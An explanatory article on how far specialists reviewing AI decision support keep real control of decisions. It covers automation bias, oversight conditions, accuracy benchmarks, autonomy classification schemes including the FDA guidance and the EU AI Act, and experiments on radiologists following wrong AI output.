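# How far specialists reviewing AI decision support keep control of decisions

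## What specialist review is and what it is meant to achieve

In specialist review of AI decision support, an AI system analyses a case and a trained person decides it. For example, a radiologist reads a head scan on which software has marked a possible bleed, a loan officer sees a credit score beside an application, or a judge sees a risk score beside a defendant's file. The specialist may accept or reject what the software shows, and the organisation running the process usually says the specialist controls the decision.

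*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) groups the reasons for keeping a specialist in this position as practical, ethical and legal. A person can take over when the software breaks down, catch wrong or discriminatory outputs, and remain answerable for decisions that affect people's lives. Some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, also require human oversight of high-risk uses. A specialist in this role does not necessarily have much influence on what happens, since one doctor may sign every report the software drafts unchanged while another with the same job title corrects a tenth of them.

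### Terms and a worked example

Narrow decision support is an AI system that analyses one kind of case and gives a person an output to use in deciding it. The head-scan software, for example, analyses only head scans. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of how military cadets use algorithmic advice, uses a definition with the same core, in which the software makes a suggestion and a human expert can accept or reject it. The AI output is whatever the system shows, whether a mark, a score, a category or a recommendation. A specialist reviewer is a person trained in the field of the decision who sees that output, such as the radiologist who reports the scan. An override is a decision that departs from the output, as when the radiologist recognises a marked "bleed" as a calcification and reports no bleed.

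In an example screening programme, 10,000 people come for a scan and 100 of them have the disease, according to their labels. A label is the answer recorded for a past case, such as a biopsy result filed with an old scan. Developers train the AI on labels, and evaluators count its errors by comparing its answers with them. The example assumes that the labels are right.

The AI's sensitivity, the share of true cases it finds in the scans, is 90%, so it finds 90 of the 100 true cases and misses 10. Its specificity, the share of non-cases it correctly clears, is 95%, so it clears 9,405 of the 9,900 healthy people and raises a false alarm on the other 495.

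| | AI marks the scan | AI leaves it unmarked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No disease | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The AI is therefore wrong in 505 cases and right in 94.95%. That percentage is less informative than it looks, because a program that cleared everybody would be right in 99% of cases and find no disease. This is why people who work in screening discuss sensitivity and specificity separately.

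A specialist working without the AI finds 85 of the 100 cases of disease. With the AI, the same specialist has two different tasks. About one in six or seven of the 585 marked scans shows disease, and the specialist has to reject the false alarms without dismissing a true case. Only about one in 940 of the 9,415 unmarked scans shows disease, and the specialist has to stay alert while finding almost none.

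Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself, as when a radiologist looks more briefly at a scan because the software left it unmarked. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, such as sending one of the 495 healthy people for a biopsy because of the mark. An omission error is missing something because the software did not point to it, which is the risk with the 10 unmarked patients. Both errors also occur outside imaging. Participants in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* acted on false alerts and overlooked harmful prescriptions when no alert appeared.

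Writers disagree somewhat about what counts as automation bias. The classic definition from aviation psychology, still quoted in the hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet*, describes people who stop looking because they use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead describes users who rely too much on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information", which suggests that they saw the information and deferred to the software anyway. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, treat these as weak and strong forms of the same thing. If software marks a harmless spot that was already visible on last year's scan, a radiologist who never opens the older scan shows the weak form. One who opens it, sees the spot and still reports a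 new finding because the software marked it shows the strong form. A prompt to check the older scan would probably help the first radiologist but would do little for the second.

Jovchevski and colleagues add that following an output is biased only if the reviewer had access to evidence against it, a restriction that matters when assigning blame. They would also not count errors forced by an unreasonable workload as bias. If a reviewer has four seconds per case and accepts a wrong output, the lack of time explains the error.

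Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, giving an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy deserves. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of a civilian aircraft. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Examiners disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases, and the experienced ones seemed especially reluctant to trust the software. The study suggests aversion as a possible explanation, but it may not explain all of these cases, since an examiner can have a decent reason for rejecting an output that later turns out to be right.

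### Aims and layers of oversight

Specialist review is a form of human oversight, which Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define in *Keeping an Eye on AI* as a deliberate effort by people to keep the risks of using an AI system for a particular task acceptably low. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to assign people to it and train them, rather than rely on someone happening to be present. A signature on a form is not enough to make oversight effective under this definition, because effectiveness depends on how far oversight makes harm from the system less likely or less severe.

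Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims, each more demanding than the last. The first is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of what it can do. For example, if a patient moves during a scan and the image is too blurred for the software to return a usable result, the radiologist reads the scan alone. Even this requires a radiologist who can still read scans unaided and who notices that the software has stopped giving usable results.

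Error detection is harder because a wrong output looks like any other. In the screening example, the specialist would have to pick out 505 wrong outputs from 10,000. Of those 505, 495 are among the marked scans and 10 are scattered through the unmarked ones.

The hardest aim is synergy, where the specialist and the AI together do better than either would alone. The reviewer must reject wrong outputs and accept correct ones. A specialist who overrode every mark would remove all 495 false alarms but would also send home the 90 patients the AI had marked correctly. Gaube and colleagues therefore count the risks that human intervention introduces as well as those from the AI.

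One account divides human oversight into three layers. Real-time oversight covers single outputs as they appear. In systemic oversight, people review many cases over weeks or months and change the system or how they use it. Compliance oversight is the enforcement of regulations and contracts. The account gives the example of software that looks for bleeding in head scans. The reporting radiologist works in real time and may ignore, correct or override an output for the patient at hand. At the systemic layer, senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers review alert rates, clusters of overrides and incident reports, and can have the model retrained or suspended. At the compliance layer, regulators and compliance officers can restrict or withdraw approval.

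A specialist reviewer usually works only in the real-time layer, which limits what even an excellent reviewer can see. Gaube and colleagues name systematic bias against particular patient groups as a risk that is not visible in individual cases. Suppose that eight of the 10 patients whom the screening AI misses belong to one ethnic group. A radiologist who catches two of them, weeks apart, has no pattern to report. In Gaube and colleagues' hiring example, software transcribes video interviews and scores the applicants, and poor audio hurts the transcription more when English is not the applicant's first language. The hiring manager can notice a garbled transcript and set that score aside, but only someone who compares groups can find out whether scores are low for the whole group.

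The layers describe roles, though, so one person can fill several. A radiologist who overrides an output can also report it upwards, and a dozen such reports may be the safety team's first sign of a problem. Someone has to set up a channel for these reports, and someone has to read them.

### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

A single sentence in a procedure manual can give a specialist the right to override. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) examine what else is needed for that right to reduce risk. They argue that an effective overseer needs four things, which are also enough when combined: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A specialist can have the right to override and still lack any of these.

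A reviewer has causal power when they can change the outcome, which requires a "sufficient causal connection" to whatever is at stake. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a process that ignores the human's input by default. Managers can also prevent reviewers from changing outcomes. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes Polish job centres that used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to change a category, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it because they feared scrutiny from above.

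A reviewer has epistemic access when they have "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". They need to understand roughly what the system is doing, where it tends to fail, how they could intervene and what each intervention would lead to, but their knowledge need not be perfect. A radiologist who sees the scan, the mark and the patient's history has a good deal of access, while a welfare officer who sees only a risk score of 7 has almost none. Training matters as much as the information on the screen. According to the EDPS, police officers and judges in the Basque Country received scores for the risk of severe partner violence, often without enough training to interpret them. They were entitled to disagree with a score but lacked the knowledge to tell when they should.

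Self-control means that the reviewer can choose any available course of action and follow through with it. Severe lack of sleep removes this ability, as does work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, such as checking the 9,415 unmarked scans. An official who has already checked 600 of them that day without finding anything still has full authority over the next scan, but may no longer have the self-control to review it properly. When the EDPS restates the four conditions, it replaces self-control with "agency", meaning that the operator must be able to override the system when appropriate, and it mentions people who hold back for fear of the consequences. Holding back out of fear is a different failure from fatigue, and an organisation checking its own review should look for both.

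Fitting intentions are intentions that suit the role, meaning that the reviewer wants to reduce the risk and will make the effort. Reviewers can lack them because of ill will, but incentives are probably the more common cause. Under Robodebt, the Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. Internal targets rewarded the number issued, and many employees passed them on without proper review. Sterz and colleagues also describe less obvious cases. A reviewer who must file a report after every override, and who doubts that the explanation will satisfy anyone, may let a wrong output stand. A hiring manager who has to find the best candidates and also guard against unfairness may find that the two duties conflict.

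The work itself can weaken reviewers' intentions. Faas and colleagues ran four workshops in which people with a background in psychology or computer science oversaw an AI that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or just under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were volunteers in a single session, and people who do this work daily would presumably find it harder to stay motivated.

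Sterz and colleagues conclude from their list that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. A reviewer who lacks one of them is therefore not morally responsible for the harm that gets through, whatever responsibility the procedure manual assigns. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm, so they end up as scapegoats.

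### Two benchmarks

The four conditions are more useful for finding out why a review fails than whether it fails, because they depend heavily on what counts as "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues leave the word vague on purpose, because contexts differ and effectiveness comes in degrees. For example, the main way to learn whether a radiologist knew enough to catch the AI's errors is to count the errors she caught.

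Assessing specialist review requires three figures: the specialist's accuracy without the AI (unaided accuracy), the AI's accuracy alone, and the accuracy of the two together (assisted accuracy). The evidence rests on two comparisons among them. Assisted accuracy should exceed AI-alone accuracy, because otherwise the specialist is not making the decisions any more accurate. Failing that, it should at least not fall below unaided accuracy, because then the software has made the specialist less accurate. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, use a similar pair of tests, with "augmentation" meaning that the combination beats the human alone and "synergy" that it beats both the human and the AI.

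A review can easily pass one test and fail the other. If the specialist in the screening example finds 88 of the 100 patients with the AI's help, that is three more than the specialist would have found alone, but two fewer than the AI would have found alone. The opposite can happen when the specialist is more accurate than the AI. For example, if a specialist is right 81% of the time alone, the software is right 73% of the time, and the specialist using the software is right 77% of the time, the review improves on the software's accuracy, but the specialist would have done better without it.

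Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people working with an AI outperformed both the people alone and the AI alone on one task, but not on another. Both tasks used the same design, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%. Together they reached 69%, much better than the people alone but worse than the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also judge when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it cannot. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the wider data.

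Across 106 experiments, most of them on decision tasks, human-AI combinations outperformed humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better, the human or the AI alone. When the human was better, the combination outperformed the human by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 below the AI. A newer analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them studies not included in the earlier set. Combinations again outperformed humans alone, by 0.53, and fell short of the better of the two, by 0.35.

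This is awkward for specialist review, because organisations often buy an AI system because it outperforms their staff, then ask those staff to correct it. However, results varied enormously around the averages, and many participants were students or paid online workers with no training in the task. In the 2026 data, online workers gained less from AI than other participants, so specialists may do better than the average suggests.

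In screening, accuracy combines two kinds of error, missed patients and false alarms. Suppose the assisted specialist finds 88 patients and cuts the false alarms from 495 to 100. Compared with the AI alone, the review has missed two more patients and spared 395 healthy people a follow-up. Total errors drop from 505 to 112, so accuracy improves even though sensitivity falls. Whether the review is better overall depends on how bad a missed patient is relative to a false alarm. Here it is better unless one missed patient is worse than about 197 false alarms. Somebody, preferably with knowledge of the disease, has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed patient before the results come in.

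How much a review could improve on the AI also depends on how many mistakes the specialist and the AI share. The specialist alone misses 15 patients and the AI misses 10. If the AI's 10 are all among the specialist's 15, no combination of their separate judgments finds more than 90. If they miss none of the same patients, a perfect combination would find all 100. Researchers can't work out the overlap from two overall accuracy figures. They need both sets of answers on the same cases, which they often do not collect. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the 2026 analysis included a measurement of the AI working alone, so for most of these experiments nobody can tell whether the person improved on the AI.

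## Classifying an AI system by how much of the decision it takes

An AI system's level of autonomy is how much of the path from data to action it covers before a person must act. Radiologists at two hospitals with equally accurate software can have very different jobs if the systems differ in autonomy.

Suppose a company sells four versions of a program that reads breast-screening X-rays. The marking version circles suspicious spots. The scoring version also rates the risk that the woman has cancer from 1 to 100. The recall version also recommends whether to call her back for more tests. The clearing version does all of this, and when it considers a scan normal, it sends the woman her all-clear without a radiologist opening the scan.

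Engineers, medical coders and regulators have all built schemes for classifying software like this. The schemes have different purposes and group these four versions differently.

### The two original schemes

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published their ten levels in 1978, in a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Paraphrased, they are:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
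| 1 | Offers no help, so the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
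| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

The main change for a reviewer comes between level 5 and level 6. At level 5 the system acts only if the person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the person objects, so a reviewer who is busy or away from the desk has in effect approved the action.

The recall version of the mammography program is at level 4, or at level 5 if one click from the radiologist books the appointment. The clearing version is at level 7 if it always gives the radiologist a list of the women it has cleared. The marking and scoring versions have no obvious place, because the scale counts options for action and a circle on an image is not one. A strict reading puts both versions at level 1, "no help", which is plainly wrong for software that shows a radiologist where to look.

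Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A designer rates each function separately, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system gets four ratings instead of a single level.

The four-function model suits analytic AI much better than the 1978 scale, because such software typically does a great deal of analysis and little or no acting. For example, a lender's software might collect an applicant's credit records, calculate the probability of default, and show the loan officer the figure with no recommendation. This software rates very low on the 1978 scale, but on the four-function model it rates high for gathering and analysis and zero for choosing and acting. The four-function ratings show where the officer's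 control is weak. She makes the choice herself, but bases it on an analysis she did not do and perhaps cannot check.

The boundaries between functions are not always sharp. Software that circles a spot on a mammogram directs the radiologist's attention, which resembles gathering information, but it must first classify the spot as suspicious, which is analysis. It seems fairest to call this partial automation of analysis, since the radiologist still has the whole image and has to work out what the spot is.

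Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model to guide design. They wanted designers to choose a level of automation for each function mainly by its effect on users' mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skills. The reliability of the automation and the consequences of its errors were secondary criteria. Later schemes retained less of this advice than of the levels themselves.

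### Appendix S: assistive, augmentative and autonomous

The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes that American doctors use to report their services and claim payment. *CPT Appendix S*, which the AMA's editorial panel revised in May 2026, sorts AI software into three categories based on what the software outputs and what role that output plays in care.

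Software is assistive when it provides clinically relevant data without interpreting them or deriving a parameter (a score, index or classification). A physician must interpret the data and write the report. The marking version is assistive, and it would still be assistive if the circle were labelled "suggestive of a mass", because the AMA allows such phrases in assistive outputs.

Augmentative software produces a number or category that differs in kind from the input. The version that gives a spot a cancer risk score of 83 qualifies, but a program that reports the spot as 14 millimetres wide does not, because adding, averaging or measuring is not enough. The AMA expects developers to validate the output against a metric that doctors already use. If none exists, they should validate the new metric for its effect on how doctors manage patients.

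Autonomous software derives its parameters and interprets them without a doctor taking part at the time. Its output should establish a definitive diagnosis or recommend specific management, and it may go on to start that management. The category has three levels:

- At level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or an intervention, and a physician uses judgment to implement or reject it.
- At level II, the software is about to act, and the physician must have a reasonable opportunity to stop it first, for example through an alert.
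- At level III, the software starts the action automatically and continues unless a physician intervenes. The physician reviews its performance, typically over many interventions.

The recall version is therefore "autonomous" at level I, even though it cannot recall anyone. A radiologist has to accept or reject every recommendation, as at Sheridan and Verplank's level 4. The label refers to the interpretation, which the software produces alone. A hospital manager could wrongly take it to mean that the software also acts alone.

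The label does reflect a change in the radiologist's work, though. With the marking version, she has to form her own interpretation before she can report anything, while the recall version shows her one she can adopt. She has the same authority in both cases, but the recall version makes it much easier for her to act on automation bias.

The clearing version is at level II if it holds each all-clear letter for a day so that a radiologist can stop it, and at level III if it sends the letters immediately.

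The revision changed more than the wording. According to the AMA's announcement, *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, applicants and reviewers had trouble distinguishing the categories, particularly assistive and augmentative. Physicians also wanted to know when they had to interpret an output and when it could stand alone. The number of AI-classified codes had also grown, from one in 2021 to 43 accepted for the code years up to 2028.

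The earlier text, the AMA's *Appendix S* (2025), classified software by the work "the machine" performed for the physician. It required a physician to interpret and report every augmentative output. The new definition drops that requirement and treats the physician's use of the numerical output as part of another service, such as a consultation. To count as autonomous, software must now reach a definitive diagnosis or make a specific recommendation, whereas a likelihood of disease could be enough under the earlier text.

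Within the autonomous category, level I used to cover "options" that a physician could contest and now covers recommendations to implement or reject. Level II used to mention an alert or an opportunity for override, and now specifies that the opportunity must be reasonable and come before the action. Level III still leaves it to physicians to take the initiative if they object, but now adds that they should oversee and review performance.

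Most of these changes help reviewers because they specify when a doctor can step in. The change to the augmentative category may instead hinder them. A risk score can now inform a treatment decision as one item in a consultation, and nobody is responsible for reporting separately on whether the score makes sense for that patient.

### The FDA's test of independent review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts software to decide whether it is a medical device, and therefore subject to the agency's oversight. Congress took some decision support software out of the legal definition of a device in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance dated 29 January, sets out how the agency reads the exclusion. Software escapes only if it meets all four criteria:

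1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

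All four versions of the mammography program fail the first criterion because they all analyse an image. Drawing a circle is therefore as much a device function as giving an automatic all-clear. The FDA's examples of non-device software include a program that uses a woman's family history, earlier mammogram results and BRCA1 status (whether she carries a gene variant that raises the risk of breast cancer) to recommend that her doctor consider more frequent mammograms. That program goes further towards a decision than one that draws a circle, but it doesn't analyse images.

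The third criterion comes closer to a test of autonomy, because the FDA reads it as requiring software to inform or influence a professional's judgment, not replace or direct it. Software that offers a prioritised list of treatments can meet the criterion, but software that gives a specific diagnosis or directive does not. However, the agency says it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that uses a radiologist's written findings to draft a summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation, which the doctor then revises and finalises. If the same software also analysed the image to produce the findings, the agency would oversee it as a device.

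The fourth criterion matters most for specialist review, because it concerns what the reviewer needs in order to disagree. The FDA recommends that developers tell the professional:

- what the software is for, and for which users and patients
- which inputs it needs, and of what quality
- how the developers built and validated the algorithm, in plain language, including what data they used and how well it performed in clinical studies
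- what is known and unknown about the patient in question, such as a missing or corrupted test result

For instance, a program might apply practice guidelines to list treatments for a patient with kidney failure. It can meet the criterion if it names the guidelines, shows how the patient's details match their conditions and flags any missing test results. With this information, a doctor could discover that the program had used an out-of-date potassium level, which they could not do if they saw only the top treatment on the list.

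The FDA holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. The agency links this to automation bias, which it expects to increase when a situation calls for urgent action. It also considers the level of automation. Its paired examples show roughly where the line falls. For instance, a program that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from blood pressure, smoking history and similar data may escape enforcement, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours will not.

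The FDA's 2022 guidance already treated time-critical software as a device. The law firm Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that the 2026 version mostly reframes earlier interpretations and moves the discussion of automation bias to the fourth criterion. Another firm, Covington, points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA has not specified when a decision counts as time-critical. A prediction for the next 24 hours counts and a one-year prognosis does not, but a lot of hospital medicine falls between the two.

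The fourth criterion has a more basic limit because it tests only whether the software is intended to make independent review possible. A developer can satisfy it with documentation that no doctor ever opens, although the FDA mentions that some developers may need usability testing. Software that fails the criterion becomes a device under FDA oversight, but failing doesn't keep it off the market or give the doctor who uses a 24-hour warning any more time.

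### The EU AI Act: classification by purpose

The European Union's AI Act classifies a system by what it is for. Article 6 sets out two ways a system can be high-risk, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, explain at length.

Article 6(1) covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if EU product law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The European Commission lists medical devices among the regulated products. EU device law generally requires outside assessment for software that informs a diagnosis, so all four versions of the mammography program would normally be high-risk.

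Article 6(2) covers a fixed list of uses in eight areas, including hiring, credit, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. The European Commission explains that human involvement does not affect this classification because it cannot change a system's intended purpose. Software that scores individuals' creditworthiness is on the list whether it rejects applicants by itself or shows its score to an officer who studies every file. Article 14 requires human oversight once a system is classified as high-risk.

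The provider's own descriptions of an AI system, in advertising as well as manuals, determine which purpose counts. According to the European Commission, a provider cannot rely on terms of service that exclude high-risk uses if its sales material promotes them. An organisation that gives an ordinary AI product a high-risk purpose, such as using a general text tool to rank job applicants, can acquire the legal obligations of a provider.

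The software's share of the decision does matter for one exemption. Under Article 6(3), a provider may exempt a system on the Article 6(2) list if the system meets at least one of four conditions. The European Commission reads all four narrowly, on the principle that an exempt system should not materially influence the outcome.

- The system performs a narrow procedural task. Software that turns scanned visa documents into text and files them in fixed folders can qualify. If it also labels documents "useful" or "less useful", it cannot.
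- It improves the result of a completed human activity, for example by flagging contradictions in a finished decision. Proposing a substantially different decision goes beyond improvement.
- It detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. It must not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task. Software that shows a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions can qualify, because it does not evaluate the claim.

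The last condition excludes most of the AI decision support that specialists review. Under the draft, a system intended to produce a specific recommendation or an evaluation of the case plays a decisive role, so it cannot count as preparatory. A provider may cite the human's role as evidence that the system's task is procedural or preparatory, but adding a requirement that a person sign off does not take the system out of the high-risk category.

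A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Scoring job applicants or scoring people for suspected benefit fraud would normally count. The exemption also does not apply to products classified under Article 6(1), so the mammography program could not qualify even if the company removed everything except the circles.

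The EU takes a stricter view of decision support than the FDA. In the United States, a doctor's ability to review a recommendation can help take software outside device regulation. In the EU, the recommendation itself is usually enough to keep a listed system in the high-risk category, however capable the reviewer is. The advantage of the EU approach is that providers gain nothing by overstating human control. The disadvantage is that deployers can learn very little from the category about how much is left for the reviewer to do.

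The May text is a draft, and even the final guidelines will not bind the courts. According to *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the consultation ends on 23 July and the target for adoption is the end of 2026, so anyone relying on a particular example should check whether a final version has replaced the draft. Under an amendment that the European Commission cites, the obligations start later than the EU first planned, on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

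### One program in five schemes

| Version | Sheridan and Verplank | Parasuraman and colleagues | Appendix S | FDA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks a spot | No clear place | Part of the analysis | Assistive | Device | High-risk |
| Gives a risk score | No clear place | Most of the analysis | Augmentative | Device | High-risk |
| Recommends recall | Level 4 or 5 | Analysis and a suggested choice | Autonomous, level I | Device | High-risk |
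| Clears normal scans unread | Level 6, 7 or 8 | Analysis, choice and action for normal scans | Autonomous, level II or III | Device | High-risk |

The two legal columns are the same for all four versions, so a hospital that knows only that its software is classified as a device, or as high-risk, cannot tell which version it has bought. It has to describe the level of autonomy separately.

The clearing version also shows why a product may need more than one level. It acts alone on scans it classifies as normal but only makes recommendations on the rest. A single label would hide either the part where the radiologist decides or the part where she does not. The FDA classifies functions separately, even within one product. For listed uses, the European Commission instead treats connected components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision, so that a provider cannot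 split a high-risk system into harmless-looking parts. Both approaches suit their purposes, but someone setting up a review needs to classify each function separately, as the FDA does, because the reviewer's task differs from function to function.

In the earlier screening example, the AI left 9,415 of 10,000 scans unmarked, and 10 of those scans came from patients with the disease. With any of the first three versions, a radiologist opens the unmarked scans and has some chance of finding the 10 cases. With the clearing version, in the last row, nobody opens them, so the programme can find at most 90 of the 100 cases, even with a perfect radiologist.

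In return, the radiologist reads 585 scans instead of 10,000, and about 15% of them show disease instead of 1%. This could be a good trade if radiologists who read all 9,415 unmarked scans would catch only one of the 10 missed cases. The programme would then lose one diagnosis and avoid about 94% of the reading, and radiologists could use some of the time saved on the difficult scans. If they would catch six, the trade looks much worse. The answer depends on how well radiologists read the scans that the software leaves unmarked, so none of the five classifications can settle it.

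### Levels describe the design

In *INSYTE*, Porter, Calinescu and colleagues propose rating AI systems on eight separate dimensions. They argue that level schemes combine characteristics that vary independently into a single scale, and that the levels are too coarse. Car makers, for instance, have resorted to "Level 2+" and "Level 2++". The same level can also mean different things in different industries. A person remains the fallback operator of a level 3 car under one widely used scheme, but not of a level 3 ship under another.

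More dangerously, people take a low level of autonomy to mean a low risk, a problem Porter and colleagues also raise. The marking version has the lowest level in the mammography series. If it tends to miss one type of tumour, and radiologists have learned to look mainly where the circles are, it could do more harm than a recall version that misses less. The level doesn't measure how accurate the software is or how hard its errors are to spot.

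A level describes what the designers intended the person to do, which is its main weakness when applied to specialist review. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* explicitly measures an AI agent's autonomy by how little the developers meant the user to take part, and gives the user five possible roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It treats autonomy as a deliberate design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. That is useful for a developer, who can choose whether the software waits for approval but not whether the approver thinks before approving.

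Suppose that two radiologists use the marking version on the same 10,000 scans. One examines each scan, dismisses most of the false alarms and finds a few cancers that the software left unmarked. The other recalls all 585 women whose scans have a circle and nobody else. The software would recall the same women if it sent the letters itself. Although the tool is designed to assist the second radiologist and leaves her in full control of every decision, the way she uses it makes it autonomous in effect.

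A radiologist who checks every all-clear that the level II version is holding, and stops the ones she doubts, may have more influence on the results than a colleague who accepts every recommendation at level I. Behaviour can also change while the classification stays the same. For example, a radiologist might check every recommendation in the first month and hardly any by the end of the year.

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have found this gap in other fields. Replying to David Kaber's critique of level models, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They write that this results in a "frustrating discrepancy" between the models' predictions and what happens in real life. They want researchers to move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems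 of real operating environments.

Classifying a system is still useful to a hospital or a lender because it establishes what happens when the reviewer does nothing and which parts of the analysis the reviewer never sees. But the classification doesn't show how the two radiologists differ. That requires comparing their decisions with the software's output, including on cases where the output was wrong.

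## How often specialists follow wrong AI output in experiments

A radiologist and a program can independently miss the same faint tumour, so making the same error does not show that the radiologist followed the program. Researchers can use experiments to distinguish coincidental errors from those caused by the AI. They either have people judge the same cases with and without the AI, or decide in advance which outputs will be wrong, and then count the extra errors people make when the output is wrong.

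Published figures for how often people follow wrong output range from about 4% to 75%, partly because researchers divide by different totals. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10 of 100 cases and misleads the reviewer in four of those 10. The rate is 4% of all cases but 40% of the cases the AI got wrong. The first rate helps estimate how much harm automation bias does across a whole workload, while the second better measures how well the reviewer catches errors.

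### From cockpits to clinics

Research on automation bias began with pilots. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 study by Mosier and colleagues in which pilots facing a simulated engine fire received an instruction from an automated checklist to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. A quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist, so the automation seems to have misled about half of the pilots.

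Skitka and colleagues saw automation bias mainly as a way to save mental effort. In a study published in 2000, people who believed that computers make better decisions than humans were only slightly more likely to act on wrong advice. In an earlier experiment, where the contradicting information was easy to see, the same belief had strongly predicted compliance. Skitka and colleagues concluded that vigilance and effort matter more when the evidence is hard to get.

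In one experiment, 120 final-year medical students used a simulated electronic prescribing system. In simple scenarios, wrong advice increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice, partly because the students looked up less of the information that could have shown the advice was wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues count the experiment as an example of the weak form of automation bias, which is failing to look up the evidence.

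Medical researchers often count "negative consultations", in which a clinician replaces their own right answer with the software's wrong one. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues that put the rate at 6% to 11% across several medical fields. They also cite a pooled estimate that wrong advice makes an incorrect clinical judgment 26% more likely. Most of that older research concerned yes-or-no decisions that did not involve images, such as whether to prescribe a drug. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera reported that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, which matters for radiologists because the early theory blamed divided attention.

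### Wrong marks and missing marks on medical images

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the best-known recent experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion in breast imaging. The researchers simulated category suggestions, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to give the system credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

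When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of cases in which inexperienced radiologists chose the right category fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. It fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. The starting figures are not unaided accuracy. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes the 80% as accuracy under correct advice. If radiologists working alone would have scored lower than that, wrong advice reduced their accuracy by less than these drops suggest. Choosing the wrong category also does not necessarily mean missing a cancer.

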